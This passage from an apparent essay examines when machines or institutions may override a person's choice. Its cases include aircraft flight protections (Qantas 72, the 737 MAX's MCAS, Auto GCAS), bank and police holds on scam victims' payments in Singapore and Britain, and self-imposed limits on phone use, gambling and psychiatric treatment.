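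Parasuraman and his co-authors improved the scale by applying it separately to four tasks: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A ground-proximity warning automates the first two tasks and leaves the others to the pilot. To decide how far to automate each task, they would first consider the effects on people, including workload, awareness of the situation, complacency and loss of skill. They would then consider how reliable the automation is and how serious the consequences of its mistakes would be.

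Billings drew a simpler contrast between management by consent, where the machine acts only if the pilot agrees, and management by exception, where it acts unless the pilot objects. If the pilot says nothing, the machine does not act under the first arrangement but goes ahead under the second.

Let *p* be the chance that the machine's proposed action is wrong, *A* the harm if a right action doesn't happen, and *B* the harm if a wrong one does. When the pilot doesn't answer, the comparison is the same as for hard stops in hospitals, and management by exception is safer if *p* is less than *A* / (*A* + *B*). If failing to act is nine times as harmful as acting wrongly, the machine should go ahead without an answer as long as it is right more than 10% of the time. How often pilots don't answer affects how much the choice of arrangement matters, but not which arrangement is better.

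That calculation assumes that when pilots answer, they answer correctly. Olson and Sarter tested this assumption in *Management by consent in human-machine systems* (2001).

### Pilots who agreed without noticing

Olson and Sarter asked 30 Boeing 757 pilots to fly eight descents each while responding to clearances, which are air traffic controllers' instructions on where and how to fly. The researchers envisioned a future in which controllers would send clearances digitally, the aircraft's computers would work out how to carry them out, and the pilot would approve the result. Every descent contained a conflict that should have made the pilot withhold approval or intervene. The researchers compared kinds of conflict, degrees of time pressure and display designs.

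Some conflicts arose because the clearance contained goals that the aircraft could not meet together, and others because the computers implemented a sound clearance wrongly. Pilots often failed to detect either kind, especially under time pressure. They were worst at detecting implementation errors, particularly when the automation did more than they expected. For example, a controller might tell a crew to descend early, and the computer might enter the descent but also delete a height restriction further along the route. A pilot who checks only that the descent was entered will accept the change without noticing the deletion.

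Such a pilot has consented to the descent but not to the deletion, much as Davidov agreed to lose some temporary files but not his wife's photographs. Olson and Sarter blamed poor feedback from the system and the pilots' difficulty in predicting what it would do next. These were professionals flying a type they knew, so the result gives little reason to expect ordinary users to do better with a prompt. The result may even overstate how well pilots notice conflicts, because conflicts turned up in every descent and gave them many chances to become suspicious, whereas on real flights conflicts are rare. On the other hand, real pilots have their own lives at stake and may check more carefully.

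Pressing "accept" under time pressure is weak evidence that a pilot has understood and accepted what follows. Management by exception, in which the computer acts unless the pilot objects, would not solve this, because a pilot who cannot spot a bad plan in time to withhold approval will not spot it in time to object either. A better remedy is to show the pilot what the computer will change, including anything the pilot did not ask for.

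Simple warnings have a related weakness. Billings describes devices that engineers added as a backup but that pilots gradually came to rely on as their main check, such as an alarm for flaps set wrongly before take-off. A Northwest aircraft at Detroit and a Delta aircraft at Dallas both crashed after their crews had apparently not checked the configuration and the alarm had not sounded. Crews who had learned to rely on the alarm could easily treat its silence as permission to take off, although nobody had designed it to mean that.

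Warnings have saved many airliners. Billings reports that crashes in which a crew flies a working aircraft into the ground, called controlled flight into terrain, fell sharply after ground-proximity warnings arrived in 1975. These devices only advise, and they work because an airliner usually has two conscious pilots and enough height left to act on the advice.

### Qantas flight 72: a correct response to false data

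On 7 October 2008, a Qantas Airbus A330 was flying from Singapore to Perth at 37,000 feet when one of its three air data units started to produce false values. These units supply the aircraft's computers with measurements such as speed, height and angle of attack. According to *In-flight upset* (2011), the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, the flight control computers responded two minutes later to false angle-of-attack readings and pitched the aircraft down. The dive injured at least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew.

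The command lasted less than two seconds, according to FlightGlobal, but it threw almost everyone not wearing a seat belt to the ceiling. A second, milder pitch-down followed nearly three minutes later. The captain told investigators that he pulled back on his stick and that at first nothing seemed to happen.

To guard against bad data, the computers ignored any reading that jumped suddenly and used the previous good value for 1.2 seconds. flyingpenguin's *Final ATSB Report on 2008 Qantas flight QF72* quotes the investigators' finding that this method was generally very effective but failed when one unit produced several spikes 1.2 seconds apart. If a new spike was present when the 1.2 seconds ended, the computers accepted it as a real measurement.

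This was the only known case in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and the related A340, according to Australian Aviation's *Computer fault blamed for QF72 Qantas nose dive*. No ordinary test programme would have revealed a fault that rare. Airbus redesigned the method, although the investigators never found what triggered the spikes.

Hard limits injured more than a hundred people on this flight, but it would be a mistake to judge them by it alone, because nobody can count the stalls they have prevented. Air France flight 447, another A330, shows what can happen without them. Ice blocked its speed sensors over the Atlantic in 2009, and the computers switched off the stall protection because they no longer had reliable data. The pilots then pulled the nose up and stalled. With the protection off, they had only a stall warning, which sounded continuously for 54 seconds. They never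 recovered, and all 228 people on board died.

A soft limit would probably not have helped much in the first dive of flight 72, because two seconds is very little time for a pilot to notice a false command, understand it and override the computer. It would have helped more if the false command had lasted longer. An override is therefore most valuable against mistakes that are slow or that recur.

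### MCAS: a system the pilots had not heard of

The automation on Boeing's 737 MAX repeatedly made the same mistake. The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, and it handled differently at high angles of attack. Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to make it handle like the older models. When a sensor indicated a high angle of attack, MCAS moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down. Boeing intended MCAS as a handling aid, not as envelope protection, but a pilot could hardly have felt the difference.

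On 29 October 2018, a badly calibrated sensor triggered MCAS on Lion Air flight 610, shortly after take-off from Jakarta. The captain countered it more than twenty times with switches on his control wheel, but MCAS could start again five seconds after he let go. He then handed control to the first officer, and the aircraft dived into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. Indonesia's investigators concluded in their final report of 2019 that the causes included MCAS's reliance on a single sensor and its absence from the pilots' manuals and training.

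The crew could have ended the problem with the two cutoff switches between their seats. Another crew had done so on the same aircraft the day before, without knowing that MCAS existed. But on older 737s, pilots could also stop the tail from working against them by pulling back on the column. Boeing had disabled that response for MCAS, and nobody had told the pilots. As with the seat-belt interlock and its plug, an override helped only people who knew how it worked.

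After the crash, Boeing sent airlines a bulletin describing the cutoff procedure, but telling pilots about the problem did not solve it. In March 2019 a false reading triggered MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, and the crew used the cutoff switches. By then the aircraft was flying so fast that they could not move the tail by hand, and when they turned the electric motor back on, MCAS pushed the nose down again. All 157 people on board died.

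The US House transportation committee concluded in 2020 that Boeing had withheld crucial information about MCAS from regulators, airlines and pilots. It also reported that Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the MAX required simulator training, so Boeing had a large financial reason to tell pilots less. Before the MAX flew again, Boeing changed MCAS to compare two sensors, act only once each time the angle of attack rose, and never push harder than a pilot could counter with the column, and regulators required simulator training.

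### Ground-collision avoidance: late, brief and hard to set off by mistake

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, also takes control from the pilot, but few people object to it. Lockheed Martin, which makes the F-16, developed it with NASA and the US Air Force. A fighter pilot in a tight turn can lose consciousness as blood drains from the brain, or become so disoriented that he flies a working aircraft into the ground. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* attributes 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes.

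The system keeps comparing the aircraft's predicted path with a stored map of the terrain. Shapiro writes in *Point of Recovery*, an article in the US Air Force's *Airman Magazine*, that it first prompts the pilot to act. If the pilot does nothing, it rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up at 5 g and then hands back control. Shapiro also lists its three requirements in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. Preventing collisions is the system's purpose, but it comes last because pilots would soon switch off a device that annoyed them by interrupting low flying or combat practice.

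The system takes over at the last possible moment, which reduces false alarms. Suppose pilots make 10,000 steep dives, and in one the pilot is unconscious. If the system took over ten seconds early, 9,999 of its 10,000 interventions would be mistakes. If it waits until all but three of the conscious pilots have pulled up, one intervention in four will be right, and the other three will only do what those pilots were about to do. Hospital software cannot reduce false alarms by waiting, because it usually receives no new information about the order between the alert and the dose.

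A student pilot from an allied air force needed the system on 5 May 2016, when he fainted during a turn of more than 8 g over the American Southwest. His instructor warned him by repeatedly calling "recover" over the radio, but the student could not hear it. The aircraft had already begun to right itself when he woke and pulled back on the stick. Mill would let anyone seize a walker when there is no time to warn him, but a warning is also useless when the person is unconscious, however much time there is.

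EurAsian Times' *F-22 ‘Disaster Averted’* describes another incident, in March 2021, when an F-22 pilot lost sight of his opponent in a practice fight and dived towards the Pacific. The system took over 4,520 feet above the water, with the nose 42 degrees down and the aircraft travelling at 800 miles an hour, so it was descending at about 785 feet per second and was under six seconds from impact. It came within 1,730 feet of the water, so a delay of a little over two seconds would have used up all the height to spare, and no pilot could read a question, think about it and answer in that time.

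The official counts of aircraft saved differ. The Air Force Research Laboratory's page *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Lockheed Martin counts 12 F-16s and 13 pilots, figures the head of its Israeli branch repeated in December 2026 when she announced that Israel would fit the system (NEWSru.co.il, *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей*, 2026). The Aviationist's *U.S. Air Force Credits AGCAS For Saving F-22s And Their Pilots* (2022) reports the highest total, the Air Force Safety Center's count of 12 F-16s and three F-22s.

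Part of the disagreement is over what counts as a rescue. Lockheed Martin counts only one of the three F-22 cases. In another, over the Gulf of Mexico in 2016, a disoriented pilot was descending at 9,400 feet a minute when an alarm sounded 1,540 feet above the sea. He recovered by himself. At that rate he was about ten seconds from the water, which was enough time for a warning to work without a takeover.

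In tests that ended in 2010, the system performed 1,670 automatic pull-ups without a failure, according to Shapiro. But a system that failed once in 560 attempts on average would still have about a 5% chance of doing the same. The record is far too short to exclude a fault as rare as the one on flight 72. Delay also carries risks. The technology worked by the early 1990s, but the Air Force halted the programme because of data that a pilot and physician, Colonel Pete Mapes, later found to be unusable. In 2001 Major Aaron George and a photographer, Judson Brohmer, died in an F-16 that lacked the system. The commander of George's old squadron believes it could have saved them.

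### Whether the pilots agreed to it

F-16 pilots know much more about Auto GCAS than the Lion Air crew knew about MCAS. In *416th FLTS testers meet with Auto GCAS survivor* (Thuloweit), the student and his instructor describe a briefing on what the system does and a checklist that requires the pilot to make sure it is on before take-off. Airbus pilots also learn about hard limits in training. This at least roughly meets the requirement that consent be informed, although the F-16 instructor admitted that he had not thought much about the software before meeting the people who tested it.

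It is less clear whether pilots agreed voluntarily. A military pilot follows the checklist because it is an order. An airline pilot could in theory look for a job flying Boeings, but few choose an employer based on how its aircraft prevent stalls. Training and disclosure therefore show that a pilot knows about the system but not that he has agreed to it, much as buying a car in 1973 did not show that the buyer agreed to the interlock.

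This missing consent matters little when the pilot is unconscious, because the takeover overrules no decision, as with emergency braking in a car. A conscious but disoriented pilot is a harder case, since he may be certain that he is flying level while the aircraft is diving. Some aircraft have a button that hands the recovery to the computer, but it helps only a pilot who realises that he is disoriented. If he doesn't realise it and overrides the system when it moves the controls, he is acting on a mistaken belief, like Feinberg's man who mistakes the arsenic for salt. But a pilot who overrides the system because it really is wrong will feel just as sure.

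Lockheed Martin says the pilot can override the system, while NASA describes it as locking the controls until the aircraft is clear of the ground. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, especially since the student added to the pull himself when he woke. An override makes sense here if it requires a deliberate action that a confused pilot is unlikely to perform by reflex. It also gives the pilot some of what consent would have, because he can still object.

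Air forces want the system. Taiwan's asked the United States to speed up installation after an F-16 disappeared at night in January 2026, according to FlightGlobal's *Taiwan urges faster Auto-GCAS installation after F-16V disappears*. The pilot, Captain Hsin Po-yi, had reported a fault that kept him from seeing his flight path or height. But an air force's request doesn't amount to a pilot's consent, since the air force also has an interest in not losing aircraft.

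### What the passengers agreed to

An airline pilot has no more personal right to the last word than a doctor, because their decisions mostly put other people at risk. The pilot can still object that hard limits will sometimes prevent him from saving the passengers, but this is a claim about safety that evidence could settle.

The passengers have a better claim to choose, but hardly any opportunity. Their tickets don't mention stall protection, and 303 people could not vote in two seconds on whether the plane should pitch down, or easily agree even if they had two months. A regulator could reasonably choose the design that kills the fewest passengers, since they would probably all accept it, but that doesn't mean they have consented to it.

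Passengers who board a plane agree to be flown by a crew trained on it. The crew of Lion Air flight 610 lacked an important part of that training, because they had not been taught about MCAS, a system that could push the nose down repeatedly. Pilots have no right to fly without safety equipment, so Boeing did not need their permission to install MCAS, but it did need to tell them about it because the passengers were depending on the pilots to notice when it went wrong.

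## Bank transfers to fraudsters: customers who reject the warning

A bank has much more time than a pilot to check whether an instruction is intended. It can call the customer, explain why a payment looks suspicious and wait for an answer. Some customers hear the explanation and tell the bank to send the money anyway.

In 2018 fraudsters persuaded a British couple, Fiona and Robin Philipp, to send £700,000 to bank accounts in the United Arab Emirates. According to Wedlake Bell's *Quincecare Duty Redefined* (2023), a police officer visited the couple at home and warned them about the fraud, but Mrs Philipp still went to a branch of Barclays and authorised the transfer. In Britain this is called authorised push payment fraud, in which the criminal deceives the account holder into sending the money, rather than stealing a password.

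Such transfers accounted for 80.8% of the scams reported in Singapore in the first half of 2026, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026* (2026). In *Second Reading of the Protection From Scams Bill* (2025), Sun Xueling, then a minister of state for home affairs, described some of the victims to Parliament. A 64-year-old woman met a man online who said he worked on an oil rig and would marry her when his project ended. For about two years she sent him money for equipment and wages, although the police and her family tried to convince her he was a fraud. She lost about S$400,000. A 33-year-old man put S$200,000 into a fake investment and tried to borrow more from his parents even after banks and the police had spoken to him.

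Nothing in these accounts suggests that the victims lacked mental capacity, and all of them had heard about the danger. In that respect they resemble a walker who listens to the warning and crosses the bridge. But unlike the walker, who knows he is on a bridge, the woman did not know whom she was paying.

### How often the bank is right, and how often people listen

Banks use automated systems that score payments for fraud risk as customers make them. The score may rise because the amount is large, the customer has never paid the recipient before, or somebody has already reported the recipient's account. A high score may lead to a message on the screen, a phone call or a hold on the payment.

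Evidence about the payee is usually more useful than evidence that the customer is behaving oddly, because people also make large and unusual payments when they buy a car or a house. *Second Reading of the Scams (Countermeasures) and Other Matters Bill* (Goh, 2026) describes a Singapore trial in which the police gave banks details of suspicious accounts. For each account they were given, the banks found another suspicious account on average.

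Public figures on false alarms are scarce. He Ting Ru, an opposition MP, asked Singapore's government to publish the error rates of its automated anti-scam orders every year (He (2026), in *Speech by He Ting Ru On Scams (Countermeasures) and Other Matters Bill*). Goh Pei Ming, the minister in charge of the bill, said the government would consider similar requests for statistics. Goh did give one figure for a different power, the blocking of websites. Only six of more than 70,000 blocking orders in 2026 led to a request for reconsideration. That is weak evidence of accuracy even for websites, because an honest owner may not notice the block or may not think an appeal is worth the trouble.

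Suppose, for illustration, that one bank transfer in 10,000 goes to a fraudster, and that the bank's system flags 80% of the fraudulent transfers and one in 1,000 of the legitimate ones. Out of a million transfers, it will flag 80 fraudulent ones and about 1,000 legitimate ones, so about 7% of its flags are correct. Now suppose the bank warns all 1,080 customers, half the victims stop, and everyone with a legitimate payment carries on. Of the 1,040 who insist, 40 are victims, which is less than 4%. On these figures, a customer's insistence is a reason to think that the payment is legitimate. A bank that wants to go beyond a warning therefore needs better evidence than the original flag.

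Many people do change their minds. The Singapore Police Force estimates that its Anti-Scam Centre and partners helped victims avoid at least S$127.1 million in losses in the first half of 2026, when victims lost S$410.6 million. But the estimate of avoided losses depends on a guess about what people would otherwise have sent, and a few large sums could account for much of it. A police team that traces cryptocurrency prevented S$8.8 million in losses through 360 interventions in 2025, about S$24,000 each, but calculating a success rate would also require the number of interventions that failed. When an MP asked about potential savings in 2025, Sun replied that the police did not track how many interventions succeeded.

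Goh told Parliament that some fraudsters also coach their victims on what to say to bank staff. If a fraudster has told a victim that the bank will invent excuses to keep the money, a warning may even make the fraudster's story more convincing.

### Singapore's restriction orders

Sun said that before 2025 neither the police nor the banks in Singapore had the legal power to stop a victim who insisted on paying. The Protection from Scams Act gave the police that power on 1 July 2025. It lets a police officer, or an officer of the department that investigates white-collar crime, order banks to stop a person's transfers, withdrawals and borrowing.

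The law, reproduced in LawPlayer's *Protection from Scams Act 2025* (2025), sets two conditions for an order. The officer must have reason to believe that the person will send money to a scammer, withdraw cash to give to one, or borrow for a scammer's benefit. The order must also be necessary to protect the person, considering how much time officers, relatives or others need to reduce the risk.

An order goes by default to the seven banks that hold most consumer deposits, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Commencement of the Protection From Scams Act* (2025). The order is therefore a much more complete veto than a hold by a single bank, which leaves the customer free to pay from an account elsewhere. It lasts up to 30 days, and the police may extend it five times by up to 30 days each, so it must lapse after about six months even if the victim still intends to pay.

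The person can apply to the police for money for food and bills. The first amount is fixed and covers basic living costs. Anyone who wants more has to show proof, such as a medical bill. The person can also appeal to the Commissioner of Police, who may decide from documents without a hearing. The order stays in force during the appeal, and the Commissioner's decision is final.

Ministers call the order a last resort, but the Act's conditions require only that it be necessary. Sun gave the example of a man who will not believe the police but trusts his sibling. If he agrees to let the sibling watch his transactions through a joint account, the police may decide not to issue an order. The promise to try persuasion first is ministry policy, as is the rule that the director of the Commercial Affairs Department or a deputy must approve each order, so a later government could relax both without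 asking Parliament.

The Act covers only people who are the target of a listed offence, mainly forms of cheating, so the police cannot use it to stop a man from putting his savings into a friend's hopeless restaurant. Sun promised that the police would act only on "clear and incontrovertible evidence" if the suspected cheat was a friend or lover whom the person knew in real life, because such cases are harder to judge. The law roughly follows soft paternalism, since it allows interference with choices based on deception but not with choices that are merely unwise.

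### Objections in Parliament, and the first twelve orders

About 90% of the people who answered the government's consultation supported the plan. A minority worried about autonomy, as did several MPs who voted for the bill. Hazel Poa argued that account holders should be able to opt out of the scheme because the money is theirs (Poa (2025), in *Speech on Protections from Scams Bill by NCMP Hazel Poa*). Under her proposal, anyone opting out would have to do so in person, attend a counselling session and wait 30 days, so that a fraudster couldn't quickly talk a victim out of the scheme. Jamus Lim also wanted an opt-out, or else to give a trusted friend or relative, instead of the police, the power to freeze the account (Lim (2025), in *Can the Government Protect People from Themselves?*).

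Sun rejected these ideas, saying that the police were in the best position to decide and that the time limit already respected personal responsibility. The time limit is a poor answer to Poa, because a customer who opts out years before any fraudster contacts her decides free of their influence, and even a temporary order overrules that decision.

Lim also doubted that the police would always recognise a scam, since fraudsters fool professionals too, and he asked whether a freeze might only delay the payment. Poa feared that a freeze could push someone in love with a fraudster to despair, and wanted the police to consult a social worker before acting. Sun replied that this would take too long, but victims could ask to speak to a victim care officer.

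A more practical objection is that the order blocks more than transfers to fraudsters. It stops automatic bill payments and freezes joint accounts, even if the other holder has done nothing unusual. Sun admitted this was not ideal, but said the banks could not make exceptions without major changes to their systems. In March 2026 the government said it would not give priority to those changes.

The right of appeal is also weaker than it should be. Someone who loses access to all their savings can appeal only to the head of the police force that issued the order. Goh explained in September 2026 that when the police order a website blocked under another law, the owner can eventually take the case to a tribunal with a judge or magistrate.

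So far the police have used the power sparingly. They issued 12 orders in the first seven and a half months, to 15 February 2026, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Restriction orders issued under Protection from Scams Act 2025* (2026). Sun had expected five to ten a month, which implied at least 37 by then. Ten of the 12 people asked for money for daily expenses, and the police approved it each time.

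One order had ended because the police thought the person was no longer at risk, two had run for the maximum period, and nine were still in force. Three completed orders are too few to establish a success rate. But the two that ran out suggest Lim had a point, because the police had spent about half a year trying to protect those people and, at the last extension, still thought they needed more time.

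In September 2026, Parliament passed a second law, which lets the police disable accounts they suspect scammers are using and restrict services for "mules", people who let criminals use their accounts. The argument from consent doesn't count against this law, because mules endanger other people. Innocent account holders can still object that the police can cut them off for up to 60 days on suspicion alone.

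### Britain: the bank must pay, but it may wait

Mrs Philipp sued Barclays, arguing that the bank should not have carried out her instructions if it had reasonable grounds to believe that somebody was defrauding her. In July 2023 the UK Supreme Court unanimously rejected this argument. DLA Piper's *Quincecare Duty Recast by the Supreme Court* (2023) quotes Lord Leggatt's judgment that a bank's duty to make the payments its customer has authorised is "strict".

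Her lawyers had relied on the *Quincecare* duty, which requires a bank to withhold a payment when it has good reason to suspect that someone acting for the customer, such as a company director, is stealing the customer's money. The bank then has reason to doubt whether the customer ordered the payment. Mrs Philipp had given the order herself, so the bank had no such doubt. According to Travers Smith, the court left her one claim, that Barclays had been too slow in trying to get the money back after the fraud was discovered.

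The judgment concerned what a bank owed its customer under the law at the time, which the government soon changed. Since 30 October 2024, banks have been able to delay a payment if they have reasonable grounds to suspect that someone other than the payer is acting dishonestly. Regulation Tomorrow's *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024) explains that the bank must establish those grounds by the end of the next business day, and must need the extra time to question the customer or somebody else. The delay can last up to four business days. The bank must tell the customer about the delay and carries some liability for it, according to Financial Institutions News' *Payment Delay Regulations to take effect on 30 October* (2024). The rules allow banks to delay payments but do not oblige them to, according to *Authorised Push Payment Fraud* (2024) by the Financial Conduct Authority,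 which regulates British banks.

The British delay and the Singapore order have different purposes. A British bank may delay a payment only to decide whether to carry it out. In Singapore, the police have already concluded that the person is dealing with a scammer, and they use the time to change the person's mind. Dworkin's bystanders at the bridge hold a man to find out what he knows, and must then let him go. Holding him until he agrees with them would be much harder to justify. The minister who announced the British rules blurred this difference when he said that banks would have time to "break the fraudster's spell" (EMM Legal, *The new Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024 gives banks more time*).

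### Who loses the money

Since 7 October 2024, British banks have also had to refund most victims, under a scheme that He Ting Ru described to Singapore's Parliament. Unless the victim was grossly negligent or withheld information the bank needed, the bank must repay up to £85,000, though it may deduct the first £100. Ignoring a specific warning can count towards gross negligence but is not automatically enough to establish it. The scheme would not have helped Mrs Philipp, because it does not cover payments sent abroad. Its limit is also less than an eighth of what she lost.

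Refunds weaken the claim that the risk is the customer's own. If a customer sends £10,000 to a fraudster within Britain and the banks refund £9,900, the banks bear most of the loss. They can then object to the payment on their own behalf, as an insurer can object to a client who leaves the front door open.

But this argument could justify too much. A legislature could promise to cover the losses from almost any personal risk, and then ban the risk because the public pays for it. Letting a customer give up the refund in exchange for having the payment go through would make the risk her own again. But a fraudster who can persuade her to send her life savings can probably also persuade her to sign a waiver, so the waiver would be meaningful only if she signed it before he contacted her.

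Refunds also give banks more reason to hold payments. Suppose wrongly delaying a £10,000 payment costs the customer £500, because she loses the car she was buying, but costs the bank only £10 in complaints. Counting everyone's losses, a hold is worthwhile if the chance of fraud is above about 5%. Without refunds, the bank loses nothing when the fraud succeeds, so it has little financial reason ever to hold a payment. With refunds, the fraud costs it £5,000, because the sending and receiving banks split the refund, and it would gain from holding any payment with a chance of fraud above 0.2%. The requirement of reasonable grounds protects customers from such excessive holds, since a 0.2% chance of fraud is hardly a reasonable ground for suspicion.

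He reports that an independent study of the British scheme found fewer frauds and smaller losses. Customers have gained if banks achieved this by detecting fraud better. But if banks did it by delaying more legitimate payments, some customers have been harmed in ways that fraud statistics don't record.

Even without refunds, people other than the victim often lose too. Sun pointed out that families support victims afterwards, and that some ask the government for help. Singapore Law Watch's *Singapore passes Bill to control bank accounts of scam victims* reports that a 60-year-old woman sent a supposed lover more than $50,000, including loans from her relatives. Goh mentioned a 68-year-old man who had sent away 80% of his savings and was about to send another S$64,000 that he had borrowed. The burden on relatives and public funds is a weak reason to stop people from spending their own savings,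 since an unwise marriage or a failed business can impose the same burden. The ban on new credit is the easiest part of a Singapore order to defend, because a loan also puts the lender at risk, and the lender may not know what it is for.

### Whether a deceived customer has agreed to pay

The woman who paid the man on the oil rig had agreed to lend money to her future husband, not to give it to a stranger reading from a script. She consented to a false description of the payment because the man who stood to gain had lied to her. She is much like Feinberg's man who mistook arsenic for salt. Mill's reason for seizing the walker also applies, since she did not want to pay a criminal, just as the walker does not want to fall into the river.

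The obvious objection is that she had repeatedly heard the truth and rejected it. Deciding whom to believe is a large part of running one's own life, and a person may know things about her lover that the police do not. Banks and the police also make mistakes. If disbelieving them counts as being uninformed, then ignoring a warning proves that the person did not understand it. Nobody could then lawfully ignore a warning, which would make it an order.

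Lim asked Parliament whether it is still cheating if a person has seen the evidence and truly wants to go on. It is still cheating as long as the victim pays because of the lie. A fraudster gets no right to the money just because somebody else told his victim the truth and she didn't believe it. But this settles only what the fraudster owes her. The bank has not lied to her, so her order may still be a valid instruction to the bank, as the Supreme Court held in Mrs Philipp's case.

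Whether others may stop the customer depends on what she has decided. It would help to ask her, "If the police are right about this man, do you still want to send the money?"

| Her answer | What she has decided | A reasonable response |
|---|---|---|
| "No, but they're wrong about him." | To help a man who may not exist | Hold the payment while somebody checks who he is |
| "They may be right, but I'll take the chance." | To gamble | Warn her, then send it |
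| "Yes, he can have it whoever he is." | To give money away | Send it |

The first answer, like that of Feinberg's patient who denies that the drug is harmful, may rest on a mistake of fact. The second is like that of the patient who says that the pleasure is worth the risk. Stopping a gambler overrules her own view of what her money is for, but stopping someone who really is mistaken does not. The case for a hold is therefore only as strong as the evidence about the payee.

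The question can fail because a fraudster who coaches his victim for the bank's call can teach her the second answer too. Bank staff would do better to ask her to explain what the police think is happening and why she doubts it, because a script is harder to follow through several questions.

Some customers who choose to gamble have also been misled by the fraudster about the odds. Suppose an investor has watched his profits grow on a fake app and tells the bank that he accepts what he believes is a 10% chance of fraud. If the true chance is 99%, he has not knowingly taken that risk. The bank should therefore show him its evidence, for example that other victims have reported the same account, before it treats his answer as final.

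If he still says 10%, the case for holding his money depends on what he and the bank disagree about. He is entitled to back his own judgement against the bank's on whether a new company will make money, since that is a prediction. But whether the company exists is a fact that somebody can look up. The police therefore have a much stronger claim to hold his money for a few days while they check a register than to hold it because they think the investment is bad.

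This distinction doesn't explain why a Singapore order should end after 180 days. If deception justifies the order, it still does on day 181 for a woman who still believes the fraudster. If she has a right to disbelieve the police, the order should have ended as soon as she had considered their evidence. Sun told Parliament that after the maximum period "the responsibility must lie with the individual", and that the police lacked the resources to continue indefinitely. A better reason is that the freeze gets harder to bear every month, while another conversation probably becomes less likely to change her mind.

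A narrower block could fairly last longer. Stopping payments to one person restricts a customer very little, whereas freezing all her accounts means she has to ask the police for grocery money. A block on a single account number would be easy to evade, since a fraudster can use several, as the one in the oil-rig case did. A monthly limit on transfers to new payees would be harder to evade and would still let her pay her rent.

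## Vetoes agreed to in advance

The police in Singapore freeze the accounts of people who never asked for it. But a woman could also ask her bank for such a freeze, years before any fraudster contacts her, and tell it to ignore her if she later wants the freeze lifted. She would be giving **advance consent**, which means agreeing now to be stopped later, even if one objects at that time. In theory, this satisfies the argument from consent because a competent adult has authorised the veto, but the veto matters only once that person is trying to get out of it.

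The usual example comes from Homer's *Odyssey*. Ulysses has to sail past the Sirens, whose singing lures sailors to their deaths, and he wants to hear them. He plugs his crew's ears with wax and has them tie him to the mast, with orders to tie him tighter if he asks to be released. When he hears the song, he signals with his eyebrows for them to let him go, and two of the men add more rope. In *Ulysses Unbound*, Pelc (2026) describes asking his graduate students how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust.

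The crew in Homer face an unusually easy case, because Ulysses knows the danger and has named the one thing he must not do, and the crew can untie him once the ship has passed. The ropes also let him hear the song, which he would miss if he had to plug his ears. Sparrow, in *Better Living Through Chemistry*, points out that Ulysses could instead have drunk so much wine that he couldn't stand. The crew would then not have had to choose between his two orders, but he would also have been helpless if the ship had caught fire.

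### People who limit their own phones

Most people who bind themselves are resisting ordinary temptations. For *Digital Addiction* (2021), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song used Facebook and Instagram ads to recruit about 2,000 American adults, who installed an app that recorded their phone use. The economists randomly gave some participants a function for setting a daily time limit on each app on their phone. When the time ran out, the person had to stop using that app. Changes to a limit took effect only the next day, so someone who wanted another hour of Instagram that night could not get it by raising the limit.

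Nobody paid the participants to set limits, but 78% set limits that constrained them and kept using them to the end. Having the function reduced their combined use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks, a total of about 31 hours per person. The average participant valued three weeks of the function at $4.20, or about 55 cents for every hour it kept them off those apps.

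The app also had a snooze button that gave people more time that day after a delay, so a limit with a snooze delay was a veto for a few minutes and a warning after that. In most cases people could not override a limit immediately, but in some they could. The 16% is therefore an average over firmer and looser limits, and we can't tell from it alone how much of the effect depended on making people wait.

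The participants had volunteered for a study of phone use, and they took part early in the pandemic, when many were stuck at home. The surveys also encouraged them to work out their ideal screen time and set limits to match. Allcott and colleagues expect that offering the function without this guidance would have had a smaller effect. The guidance probably also improved consent, because each participant had to decide what she wanted before the app enforced it.

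The results support trusting the earlier decision, at least for phones. People in the control group underestimated their use over the next three weeks by only about 4%, so they knew their own habits fairly well. But the later self is also competent, since a woman scrolling at midnight understands what she is doing. The limit is easy to defend because it inconveniences her very little and she can change it for the next day.

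### Gamblers who ban themselves

Gambling self-exclusion is much stricter. In Great Britain, a free scheme called GAMSTOP shuts a person out of all licensed gambling websites for six months, a year or five years. The gambler chooses the period and cannot shorten it. The ban continues after the period ends until he asks for access again, and then he has to wait another 24 hours.

A ban this long would be hard to justify for Instagram. It is easier to justify for gambling, because a gambler can lose his house in one night and the ban leaves him free to spend his money on anything else. The ban does not cover unlicensed websites, so, as with the seat-belt interlock, determined people who know where to look can get around it.

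The benefit of such a ban is hard to measure because people often sign up after a terrible loss, and many of them would have gambled less over the next few months anyway. Suppose a man usually loses £400 a month, loses £1,000 in the month before he signs up, and then loses £200 a month. The ban seems to have saved him £800 a month if we compare his later losses with that month, but only £200 if we compare them with his usual losses. Even £200 is too high if he has moved some of his betting to websites where his losses aren't counted. A convincing evaluation would compare him with similar gamblers who wanted a ban but couldn't get one yet, much as the phone experiment used random assignment.

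### Patients who tell doctors not to listen

Psychiatric patients can sometimes bind themselves to treatment. Gergel and Owen (2015), in *Fluctuating capacity and advance decision-making in Bipolar Affective Disorder*, write that people who know mania will almost certainly do them enormous damage may prefer to let others they trust enforce treatment, however traumatic it is. *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives* explains that the patient signs a directive agreeing in advance to involuntary admission or treatment. A member of the treatment team also signs, and the patient cannot revoke the directive during the kind of crisis it was written for. Dutch law explicitly provides for these directives, while German law does not.

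In 2017 the charity Bipolar UK emailed a survey to its mailing list, and 932 people diagnosed with bipolar disorder completed it. About 77% thought a self-binding statement was a good idea and 10% thought it was not. *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* (Gergel, Das and colleagues, 2021) analysed the written reasons of 565 respondents, 463 of whom were in favour. Of those 463, 89% said that illness distorts their thinking. Far fewer mentioned practical benefits such as a lower risk of suicide.

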